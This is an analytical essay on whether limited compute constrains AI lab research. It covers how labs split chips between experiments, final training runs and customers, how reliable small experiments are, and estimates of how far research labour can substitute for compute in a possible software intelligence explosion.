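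The 14% may well be too high. $470 million a month spread over 30,000 agents is about $22 an hour each, enough to rent 11 H100s at $2 an hour. This is a lot for one agent, because a group of chips normally serves many requests at once. Perhaps most of the growth came before April, in which case the September share could have been only a few percent. Or perhaps much of the internal use happens outside the main platform, in jobs such as generating training data. Some internal use is also unrelated to development, since sales and operations staff use Claude too.

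There is better evidence about how much the agents produce than about how much compute they use. Rai reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The number of experiments could have grown by much less, because much of the code has other purposes and AI systems may write longer code than people do. But if even a small part of the increase went into preparing experiments, Anthropic could have far more of them ready to run than before.

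Agents and experiments compete for chips. An agent that prepares an experiment in an hour and then waits two days for the result uses little inference compute compared with the experiment. In that case, the lab will run short of chips for experiments long before agents take up most of its chips. But if agents spend most of their time reading code, debating designs and checking each other's work, internal inference could use a lot of compute even if the number of experiments stays the same.

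### How labs decide who gets the chips

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its shared pool of chips, but it has built its own software to distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, UA.News reports. The more easily work can move between chips, the more directly different uses compete for them.

The prospectus does show that keeping chips for research is expensive. Anthropic says "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware, and each dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 of revenue. If the customers it couldn't serve would have paid at the same rate, moving $100 million of compute from research to serving could have brought in almost $700 million in revenue. Anthropic still kept at least 66% of its compute spending for training, research and internal use.

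Anthropic may not have been free to reassign much of its internal compute at short notice. But it also tells investors that it uses so much compute internally because each version of Claude helps build the next, so the gains compound. Zvi reads this feedback loop as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On this view, giving up research compute for immediate sales would make later models worse and reduce later sales.

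The shortage may last for years. Anthropic told investors in a draft of the prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If it does last, taking chips from customers to run more experiments would remain expensive even as the fleet grows.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a similar shortage. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the "pain" of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time". In his account, almost any mathematically sound idea can produce good results, so OpenAI has to choose what to do first. He expects text models to lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, which helps explain why the company is concentrating on them.

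In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and colleagues say the company's bigger long-term priority is an automated researcher that can generate new ideas. If OpenAI succeeds, that researcher will need inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas.

Chen helps decide which ideas get compute at OpenAI. The podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes a lab of 500 people in which he ranks about 300 research projects. This suggests that senior leaders allocate at least some compute by judgement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rule for dividing chips between research and products. If AI tools let each project prepare twice as many experiments, Chen would have to turn down a larger share of the experiments unless OpenAI found more chips.

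## Calculating how many more experiments the budget allows

The number of extra chips a lab needs depends on how many more experiments its researchers can prepare. Making the coding five times faster won't let them prepare five times as many, because they also have to think of ideas, design tests and interpret results.

Suppose coding takes a fraction p of the researcher time per experiment and becomes s times faster. The other work still takes 1 − p of the original time, while coding now takes only p/s. The number of experiments that researchers can prepare grows by this factor:

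1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Say an experiment takes ten hours of a researcher's time, five of them spent coding. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes one hour, and the whole experiment takes six. The researcher can then prepare 1.67 times as many experiments. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes three times faster, the researcher can prepare only 1.25 times as many.

These values of p and s are invented, but for any p the factor can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however fast coding gets. Even if coding became 45 times faster, matching the growth in Anthropic's code per engineer, researchers who used to spend half their time on coding could prepare only 1.96 times as many experiments. For a much larger factor, AI would have to speed up the rest of the work too. If it made 90% of the work ten times faster, the factor would be 5.3.

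A lab needs 1.67 or 1.25 times as much experiment compute to run all the extra experiments at the same sizes as before.

### Taking compute from final runs and customers

The headroom factors below are simple arithmetic on figures from Epoch AI and AI 2027, neither of which has published such factors itself. The calculation is:

headroom = (experiment compute + compute taken from other uses) ÷ experiment compute

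Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs and $4.5 billion on the remainder. If the whole remainder went to experiments, cancelling every final run would have let OpenAI run 1.11 times as many, which is short of even the smaller increase of 1.25. Also taking the $1.8 billion spent on customer inference would have raised the factor to about 1.5, still below 1.67, and left OpenAI with no new models and no service for its customers.

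The final-run share is uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the result. Two of the more extreme estimates above are 2% and 31%. Cancelling final runs would multiply the number of experiments the budget allows by 1.02 with the first estimate and by 1.45 with the second.

The result for customer inference is similar at Anthropic. The company spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use, so redirecting the rest to those uses would have increased their compute by a factor of 1.5 at most.

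The answer changes a great deal if only part of the remainder counts as experiments:

| What counts as experiments at OpenAI in 2024 | Amount | Compute taken from other uses | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except final runs | $4.5 billion | Final runs, $0.5 billion | 1.11 |
| Everything except final runs | $4.5 billion | Final runs and customer inference, $2.3 billion | 1.5 |
| Spending labelled "research" | $2 billion | Spending labelled "training", $3 billion | 2.5 |
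| AI 2027's guess for "research experiments" | 4% of all compute | AI 2027's guess for "training runs", 40% | 11 |

The last two factors are misleadingly high because both "training" categories probably include large trial runs. A lab that cancelled those runs to do more small tests would give up some of its most informative experiments.

If the lab cancels only the $0.5 billion of final runs, the factor falls from 2.5 to 1.25 when experiments cost $2 billion. AI 2027 guesses that experiments are about 6% of development compute, or $0.3 billion. With that figure, the factor falls from 11 to 2.7. That guess seems too low, so even 2.7 is probably too high.

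A more plausible range for experiments is $1.7–2 billion, or 34–40% of development compute. In that case, $2.5–2.8 billion of the remainder went to other work, such as synthetic data, internal use and unreleased models. Moving a quarter of that compute to experiments would increase them by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, slightly more than cancelling every final run would. Increasing them by a factor of 1.67 would take 40–53% of the compute used for other work. So what the remainder contains matters more than the exact cost of the final runs.

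How well the chips are connected also limits which experiments they can run. AI 2027 says that in 2024 OpenAI seems to have had only one cluster of about 100,000 H100s and rented the rest of its chips from several suppliers, probably without good enough connections between data centres for a larger run. Chips from a cancelled final run could therefore run a near-frontier experiment, but scattered chips that had served customers would be more useful for small ones.

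### Adding new chips

Growth in total compute makes room for many more experiments than reallocating existing compute does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5 times, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The electrical power of its data centres roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt, account for the rest of the increase.

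OpenAI's capacity for development grew more slowly than its total capacity because development's share of compute spending fell. That share was about 74% in 2024 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, about half in 2025. Applying these shares to the year-end capacities gives about 286,000 H100-equivalents for development in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many. If the 2025 share was closer to 60%, as the leaked audited accounts suggest, development capacity grew about 3.7-fold.

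The capacity estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. At a 50% share, that range alone allows for growth of 2.2 to 3.8 times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the inputs to these intervals involve some guesswork.

If a lab's development compute tripled every year at a steady rate, it would reach 1.67 times its starting level in less than six months, and 1.25 times in about eleven weeks. The faster coding in these examples is a one-off gain, while compute keeps growing. A lab whose compute grows this quickly may even run short of prepared experiments, unless it hires many more researchers or makes each experiment bigger.

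New chips are expensive, though they cost less per unit of computing than they used to. OpenAI's total compute spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. If its fleet grew at a constant percentage rate within each year, its average capacity rose about 4.2-fold. The cost per H100-equivalent would then have fallen from about $3.60 to about $2.10 an hour.

That trend may not have continued in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that hourly chip prices had risen by about 30% that year. Capacity that is available quickly can cost much more. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, at up to $15 billion a year, covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the first Colossus site, plus part of the second. Dividing the maximum price by the first site's capacity alone gives about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the true price is lower.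 Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium.

A lab that doesn't want to pay such prices has to wait. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Capacity in data centres that aren't ready yet takes longer. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of capacity with AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. That is about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, OpenAI should get access to the first chips in the first half of 2027 and to all of them by early 2028.

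Such plans can also fail. ServerNews reports that shortly before the OpenAI deal, TensorWave lost an agreement to rent up to 650 megawatts at a Texas site because the parties missed the deadline for completing it.

Growth at this speed can't last very long. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they use about 80% of the world's supply within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Continuing to quadruple would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

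### Why growth may not allow more near-frontier experiments

Near-frontier experiments grow with the largest final run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the compute for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4–5 each year since 2010, faster than the threefold growth in OpenAI's development capacity.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of development compute and its final run takes 10. A near-frontier experiment with a fifth of the final run's compute takes 2 units, so the lab can run 20 of them with 40% of its development compute. A year later the lab has 300 units, but the final run takes 45 and a near-frontier experiment takes 9. The same 40% is now 120 units, which is enough for only 13 near-frontier experiments, though it allows three times as many small experiments of a fixed size as before.

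This can't continue indefinitely either. In the example, the final run grows from 10% of development compute to 15% in one year, and at the same rates it would reach 76% after five years. The growth of final runs would have to slow before that point, and the number of near-frontier experiments would stop falling.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 was probably different. GPT-5 seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's largest final run may not have grown that year. If it didn't, threefold growth in development capacity would have allowed about three times as many near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI says it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the growth rate of 4–5 times may be out of date.

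Ordinary experiments have been getting bigger as well. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 pre-training improvements adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Excluding papers whose experiments used negligible compute, the total per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year. If a lab's experiments grew at that rate, a lab that tripled its compute in a year could run only 1.2 times as many.

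### How many experiments the money buys

The midpoint estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run is $390 million. At that cost, $4.5 billion would pay for about 11 runs. At a thousandth of that cost, it would pay for more than 11,000. The last column of the table below shows the number of runs if only $2 billion goes to experiments.

| Compute per experiment | Cost of each | Number for $4.5 billion | Number for $2 billion |
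|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4.5's final run | $390 million | 11 | 5 |
| A tenth | $39 million | 115 | 51 |
| A hundredth | $3.9 million | 1,150 | 510 |
| A thousandth | $390,000 | 11,500 | 5,100 |

Labs can increase the number of experiments far more by making each one smaller than by moving any amount of money from final runs to experiments. Cancelling $0.5 billion of final runs would pay for one more run the size of GPT-4.5's, or nearly 1,300 experiments a thousandth of that size.

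Many useful ideas started with small experiments. Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 improvements with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They could also have developed about half using no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in a little over a day.

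These figures understate the compute that research requires, because Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers. That leaves out unpublished failures and most of the later tests of whether an idea also helps a large model.

### When small experiments predict large results

The main recent evidence in favour of small experiments comes from *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers had found that scaling laws from models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the usual cause is poor hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

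They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the results and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 16 combinations the results were still too noisy, and with 64 the law was visible but imprecise. They needed 256 combinations to fit the law accurately.

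Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within a small margin of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The extra runs use little compute. When developers increase the training data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at 34 million parameters therefore takes only a quarter of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

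Lourie and colleagues used this approach to study where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. It had taken the field nearly three years to settle on putting them before the other operations in each block ("pre-norm") instead of after them ("post-norm"). Their experiments favoured the same answer and cost about as much as 4.6 billion-parameter runs. (Nearly all of that paid for the largest models they tried, with 134 million parameters.)

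Even so, interpreting the result required some judgement. When Lourie and colleagues extrapolated beyond the sizes they had tested, one reasonable way of fitting the scaling laws predicted that post-norm would eventually win, while another kept pre-norm ahead. They preferred pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune and did better within the range they had measured.

The largest model in that study is also tiny by frontier standards. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a more ambitious case, in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. According to the paper, only larger runs can confirm such predictions.

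### When small experiments mislead

A small experiment can exaggerate the value of an idea. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training), with ten alternatives. The fastest alternatives matched AdamW's performance 1.4 times as quickly on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as quickly on models with 1.2 billion.

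If a 1.4-fold speed-up held at the frontier, a $390 million training run would cost about $111 million less. A 1.1-fold speed-up would save $35 million. The speed-up might shrink further in a model much larger than 1.2 billion parameters.

Many earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that much of this speed-up came from comparing them with badly tuned versions of AdamW. In one widely used setup, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. More experiments wouldn't fix this kind of error if they repeated the bad comparison.

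The opposite mistake is to reject an idea that would help a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements become more valuable as compute grows, and may look modest in a small experiment. Researchers may have to use a lot of compute to recognise them. Some abilities also don't show up in small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until developers train them with a lot of compute.

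Small experiments on training data can also mislead. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight change in the learning rate reversed which version performed better. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the rankings from small models often disagreed badly with those from well-tuned billion-parameter models.

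Wang and colleagues' remedy takes little extra compute. They trained the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. This made the models worse, but they ranked the data much more reliably, and their rank correlation with the larger models rose above 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic about data. They restrict their method to changes in the model, because changing the data breaks the link between how well a model predicts text and what it can do. The two views are compatible, since Wang and colleagues' main result concerns how well models predict text.

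Suppose a lab screens 1,000 ideas at $390,000 each, then tests the best 50 at $3.9 million each and the best 5 at $39 million each. The total is $780 million. If faster coding raises the number of ideas 1.67-fold and the lab still keeps only 50 and 5 for the later rounds, the total rises to $1.04 billion. That is 1.33 times as much experiment compute, compared with 1.67 times if every round grew in proportion. But because the lab is choosing the same 50 from a larger pool, it is more likely to drop a good idea that looks modest in the first round.

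### Getting more from the same chips

Since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, as Denain and Wu point out, a lab may be able to fit more of them onto the chips it has. If chips sit idle for 30% of the time and better software cuts this to 15%, the lab can run 1.21 times as many experiments. Raising utilisation from 20% to 30% while the jobs are running would add another factor of 1.5. (These percentages are invented, since labs don't publish the real ones.)

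SmolLM3's compute log gives a rough idea of how many more experiments avoiding failures would allow. Hugging Face could have run 1.4 times as many ablations if it had spent the chip-hours for restarts and debugging on them instead.

Running chips more efficiently can also change an experiment's results. Wen and colleagues used large batches to keep their hardware fully occupied. Another team used smaller batches and found that other optimisers performed best. Wen and colleagues think the difference in batch size explains much of the disagreement, so a lab can't simply choose the setup that keeps its chips busiest.

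Stopping unpromising experiments early also saves compute. If a lab stops half of its experiments after a quarter of their planned length, the average experiment takes 62.5% as much compute, and the lab can run 1.6 times as many. Barnett expects researchers to stop experiments earlier and make them smaller if compute becomes scarce.

The evidence on whether early results are reliable is mixed. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small experiments identify the best training data for a billion-parameter model. Runs stopped partway gave decisions as good as completed runs that used the same compute. Wen and colleagues found that early results can be misleading for optimisers, because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A lab might therefore stop data experiments early but let optimiser experiments finish.

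Making experiments smaller also makes them less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) measures reliability by decision accuracy, the share of all dataset pairs for which small and large models give the same ranking. Random guessing would score about 50%. *DataDecide* finds that decision accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Halving the compute for every experiment would therefore let a lab run twice as many, while reducing decision accuracy by only about 30% as much as a tenfold cut would.

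How far researchers can shrink an experiment depends on what they measure. In *DataDecide*, scores on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat trivial guessing only when they came from partly trained versions of the target model itself. Choosing a more predictable test can therefore save more compute than shrinking the experiment, if the test measures something the lab cares about.

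Labs can also allocate their runs better. Lourie and colleagues calculate that with M random combinations of hyperparameters, the expected error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. In larger models γ falls to about 1, so doubling the runs cuts the error to a quarter. If γ is 4, doubling the runs cuts it only to 71%. Finding good settings therefore takes far fewer runs with a large model than with a small one. Lourie and colleagues used this to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model sizes, but they haven't yet tried the method in practice.

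Choosing better ideas can have the same effect on progress as running more experiments. If 15% of a lab's experiments succeed instead of 10%, the lab gets as many successes as it would from 1.5 times as many experiments. How much extra research labour can improve the choice of ideas is a separate question.

Several modest efficiency gains could together cover the 1.67-fold increase without taking compute from the final runs. If a lab gained a factor of 1.21 from less idle time and 1.6 from early stopping, and the two gains were independent, it could run 1.94 times as many experiments. Achieving these gains would also be quicker than buying chips, though it would depend on good engineering and on researchers stopping the right experiments.

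The table below compares the sources. The factors for utilisation, early stopping and better choice are illustrative, and the delays are rough judgements except where they come from the contracts and company statements above.

| Source | Factor | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling all final runs | 1.11 if the whole remainder is experiments, 1.25 if experiments cost $2 billion | No new models | Little |
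| Taking all customer inference as well | 1.5 if the whole remainder is experiments | Customers and revenue | Little |
| Moving a quarter of the remainder's other work | 1.3–1.4 if experiments cost $1.7–2 billion | Less synthetic data, internal use and unreleased training | Little |
| Adding new chips | About 3 a year for experiments of a fixed size, possibly below 1 for near-frontier experiments | Billions of dollars | Weeks to install delivered chips, a year or more for some new contracts |
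| Making experiments smaller | 10 at a tenth of the size | Less reliable results and more checking at scale | None |
| Raising utilisation | 1.2–1.5 | Engineering time | Weeks to months |
| Stopping early | 1.6 | Some wrong decisions | None |
| Choosing better experiments | Equivalent to 1.5 | Researcher time | Depends on the method |

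## Judging whether more research labour helps when experiment compute is fixed

A lab with no spare chips might still gain from faster coding. Researchers who spend less time on code can design each experiment more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, or speed up the training software. The lack of spare chips matters little if this work can substitute for compute. Otherwise, any extra experiments that researchers prepare have to wait until chips are free.

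The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, so more labour is useless without more compute.

### Ten times the labour with the same compute

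The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (by people or AI agents), and γ is the weight on compute:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ) at σ = 1, and at σ = 0 effort is the smaller of K and L if both inputs start at one unit.

Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, then raises labour tenfold and keeps compute fixed. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8 times the original level. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

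| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity (σ) matters a great deal for a tenfold increase in research labour but very little for a small one, unless it is close to 0. Making coding five times faster, when it takes half of a researcher's time, gives the 1.67-fold increase in the top row. For an increase of that size, the weight on compute matters more than whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58. With σ = 1, raising that weight from one half to two thirds reduces the growth in research effort from 1.29-fold to 1.19-fold.

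If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research output, however much labour is added. The elasticity is therefore central to the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without new chips.

### Two estimates from the same four labs

The main attempt to measure the elasticity at frontier labs comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and their main regressions use 27 firm-years, meaning one lab in one year. (The periods they list for the four labs add up to only 25.)

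They assume that labs minimise costs, so the way a lab's mix of inputs responded to prices should reveal the elasticity. With w for wages and r for the price of compute, they estimate:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

But a fixed amount of compute buys fewer useful tests if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They define this number as research compute divided by training compute, T, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The equation then gains a term:

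ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1−σ) × ln T

The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute and labour were complements, compute's share of labs' spending should have fallen as it got cheaper, but it rose. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of that run's compute costs 100 times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace the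 experiments with labour.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods:

| Version | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

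They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, whereas 2.58 is above it. The difference between 0.89 and 1 isn't clearly statistically significant. Still, calculating the price of compute differently changes the result from strong substitutes to slight complements, which is reason to treat the 2.58 with a lot of caution. Labs also had other reasons to buy more compute per employee in these years, such as the discovery that larger models performed better, and the regression may attribute some of that growth to prices.

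### The assumed split between research and training

Neither regression uses data on research compute, because the labs don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each lab's models and assumed that research compute was always one third of the total. The fraction comes from the same press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending that lists $1 billion for "research" and $3 billion for "training".

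One third is probably far too low as an estimate of the ratio's level. OpenAI's "training" label seems to cover much more than final runs, while the training compute in Whitfill and Wu's data comes from individual models and so mostly covers final runs. Epoch AI's split of OpenAI's spending implies that the remainder was about nine times the spending on final runs, which is 27 times the one-third estimate. Even if only $1.7–2 billion went to experiments, the ratio was 3.4 to 4.

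This doesn't affect either elasticity. Replacing one third with nine adds ln 27, or about 3.3, to the left side of the equation for every lab in every year, so the fitted line moves up by 3.3 and its slope stays the same. The ratio can even differ between labs, because Whitfill and Wu allow each lab its own constant.

A ratio that changes over time would bias the estimate. Suppose wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute while the ratio of research to training compute steadily tripled. The data would then miss part of the growth in research compute, and the correct raw-compute elasticity would be 3.06, not the estimated 2.58. If the ratio fell to a third, the correct elasticity would be 2.11. The ratio would have to fall 38-fold to bring the elasticity down to 1, so moderate changes wouldn't overturn the raw-compute result.

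The near-frontier result is much more fragile. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The regression then has to estimate how labs substitute between labour and an input that never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

### Does the method push the second estimate towards zero?

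Whitfill and Wu don't say in which direction the error would go. Their equations allow a check, which is not in their paper.

With K set to T ÷ 3, the left side of the near-frontier equation is ln T − ln L − ln 3. The right side also contains ln T, which fully accounts for the ln T on the left and leaves only headcount to be explained. The estimated elasticity therefore equals the effect of relative prices on headcount, at a given level of training compute, with the sign reversed, and it contains no separate information about research compute. An estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was about 0.1% higher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

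A lab can respond to cheaper compute by buying more of it or by employing fewer people. The one-third assumption rules out the first response at a given level of training compute, leaving only the second. If the true elasticity were 1, the regression would give 0.5 if half of the adjustment came from buying research compute, and 0 if all of it did.

Errors in the training compute figures have a similar effect, even if the one-third ratio is right. Take a true elasticity of 0.5. For the raw-compute regression to give 2.58 anyway, training compute must have risen by about 4.2% for each 1% rise in relative wages. If random errors make up a share e of the variation in measured training compute that prices don't explain, the near-frontier estimate becomes:

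0.5 × (1 − 4.2 × e)

The estimate is about 0.3 with an error share of 10% and slightly below 0 with an error share of 25%. Errors of this size are plausible because Epoch AI infers the compute for some models from benchmark scores, and Whitfill and Wu reuse the previous year's figure when a lab released no major model.

So the method probably pushes the estimate towards zero, though nobody can say how far without real data on research compute. The true elasticity could be close to 0, but a moderate value such as 0.5 could produce the same estimate. When Whitfill and Wu allow for data errors, values up to about 0.7 also lie within two standard errors.

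The overlap also weakens one of their reasons for doubting the raw-compute version. Adding training compute to the regression changes the elasticity, which they say shouldn't happen if that version is correct. But research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute would lower the elasticity even if the raw-compute version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

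### Why compute might not block progress

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues against a strict compute limit. He begins with the sceptics' best argument, which draws on economists' estimates of how easily labour can replace capital in other industries. These estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute are weighted equally, unlimited labour could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2 at the low end and 100 at the high end. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6.

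Davidson thinks these ceilings are too low for AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas the debate is about labour growing by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to measure short-run effects. Over longer periods, firms adapt their methods to use more of whatever is plentiful, and the measured elasticity is closer to 1. A lab with millions of fast AI researchers might make such changes within weeks.

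Economic estimates also count workers without adjusting for skill. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is a guess by a few people, but it fits the earlier example in which a higher success rate had the same effect as running more experiments.

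Davidson's most important argument for the compute split is that the compute needed per experiment isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train a model of the same ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can reply that experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

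That is a good objection to an elasticity of exactly 0, but not a conclusive one. The leading labs may have taken a growing share of the world's supply, so a single lab's supply may have changed differently. These labs also hired very quickly during those years, so progress may have stayed steady because more researchers partly made up for fewer large experiments. That would suggest that labour can replace some experiment compute, but it wouldn't show how much. If Davidson is right about the decline, Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio of research to training compute may also be wrong.

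Some improvements need few large experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Davidson thinks a lab needs only one good route of this kind, and will choose whichever makes the best use of plentiful labour. But the gains from some routes soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in efficiency.

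Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the ceiling is about 32 times today's pace, so compute would limit progress only after labour had grown enormously. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He bases the range on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, and calls the work a rough research note.

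### Why compute might block it after all

However good a machine learning idea looks, somebody has to train a model to find out whether it works, and a small test can mislead, as it did with the new optimisers. Better researchers can choose tests more wisely, but the gains will shrink once they have removed most of the waste. New ideas also tend to get harder to find, so a lab may need more experiments just to keep progressing at the same rate.

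In Whitfill and Wu's model of self-improving AI, the growth of algorithm quality A depends on research effort and on a term A^φ, which captures whether ideas become easier or harder to find. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute stays fixed, research effort cannot rise above a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that each discovery makes later proportional gains easier. But in that case, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

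The ceiling is slightly less rigid than this suggests, because their raw-compute model leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. The omission makes no difference for near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms enlarge those experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

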